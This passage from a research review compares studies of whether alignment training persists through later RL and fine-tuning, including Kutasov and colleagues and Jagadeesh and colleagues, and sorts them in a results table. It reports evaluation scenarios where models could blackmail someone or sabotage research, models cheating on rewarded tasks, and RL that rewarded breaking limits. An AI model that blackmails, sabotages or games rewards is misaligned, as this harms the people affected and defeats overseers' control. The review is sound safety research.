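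These results suggest that two-option questions make alignment look more durable than it is in realistic work. The models differed in their answers to the questions but not, on average, in their behavior as agents. Each condition had only one training run, so the smaller differences between conditions could easily be due to chance.

### RL that rewards the behaviour

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report a more encouraging result from Anthropic, but their later training continued to support the behaviour. They trained four versions of a model in the company's smaller Haiku class. One had only general SFT. The other three first trained on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, and then had SFT on the same general examples, on examples focused on harmlessness, or on answers to questions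 about the model's values.

The researchers continued training all four versions with RL and tested them along the way, including in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or sabotage research. The versions that started out better aligned kept their advantage, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the earlier training and the RL reinforced each other.

However, the RL tasks targeted harmlessness, and the researchers chose them because they thought these were the most likely to reduce misconduct. Like a study that follows patients while the clinic is still paying them for clean samples, this doesn't show what would happen if the support stopped.

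The experiment is more informative about catch-up. The version with only general SFT improved with the same harmlessness training as the others but, unlike many comparison groups in education, did not catch up. Early alignment training may give a model something that later rewards for good conduct do not, at least over the length of this run.

Kutasov and colleagues also treat the lasting improvement as evidence that training for capabilities had not caused the misconduct of earlier Claude models, but an improvement that lasts through RL that rewards harmlessness can't establish that. They are more cautious elsewhere and do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

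Alignment training can also be done with RL. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model on 95% standard RL data and 5% data that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared it with a model that had the same amount of RL on standard data alone.

The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. The rewards mattered more than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on a selection of ten tests.

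They describe the gains as persistent, meaning that they resist pressure. In one experiment, they instructed the models to act as a source of bad medical advice. The comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, a loss of 64%, while the score of the model with trait training fell from 0.455 to 0.336, a loss of 26%. The models weren't trained between the two measurements, so the experiment shows how well the behaviour withstands a hostile prompt. The behaviour could still fade when the model trains on something else.

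In a second experiment, they did change the weights by fine-tuning models on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far scores fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Model before any RL | Model with trait RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench, a test of medical conversations | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and conduct | −0.46 | −0.07 |
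| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The medical advice still got much worse, but the damage spread less to other behaviour. This fine-tuning opposed the traits, so the losses are not fadeout. The comparison model had no RL of any kind, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary RL might have produced the same resistance.

A test of fadeout could use the existing models. It would remove the 5% of trait data, continue the standard RL, and measure how much of the 9.1-point advantage remained. The model trained on standard data alone could also continue training, as the comparison group.

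### Sorting the results

The table sorts the studies of alignment and values by how the later training treated the behaviour.

| Study | Later training | Relation to the behaviour | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cho and colleagues | RL on mathematics or code | Unrelated | Safety about the same or better |
| OpenAI | SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning | Unrelated | Difference remained on multiple-choice questions, none on average as agents |
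| Bhatia and colleagues, public data | Preference training | Mostly unrelated | Neutral answers fell by 5 to 24 points |
| Bhatia and colleagues, created data | Preference training | Reinforced in one version, opposed in the other | Little change with PPO, more with DPO |
| Google DeepMind | Later stages of commercial training | Unknown | Little difference on safety tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | RL on harmlessness | Reinforced | Early advantage remained |
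| *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, task reward only | RL that paid for breaking limits | Opposed | Safe completion fell from 72.9% to 25.0% |
| *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, with penalty | RL that penalised breaking limits | Reinforced | Safe completion rose from 72.9% to 91.7% |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | SFT on bad medical advice | Opposed | Smaller losses than a model without RL |

The unrelated cases look better than the 88% loss that de la Fuente and Conmy found after later SFT, but none of them began with a comparably short alignment fine-tuning. Cho and colleagues tested safety that came from the models' original training, and OpenAI used 340 million tokens of documents. The better results may therefore be due as much to more robust initial behaviour as to RL doing less damage than SFT. Training one copy of de la Fuente and Conmy's model with RL on mathematics problems and another with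 SFT on the same problems would separate these explanations, provided that both copies learned the same amount.
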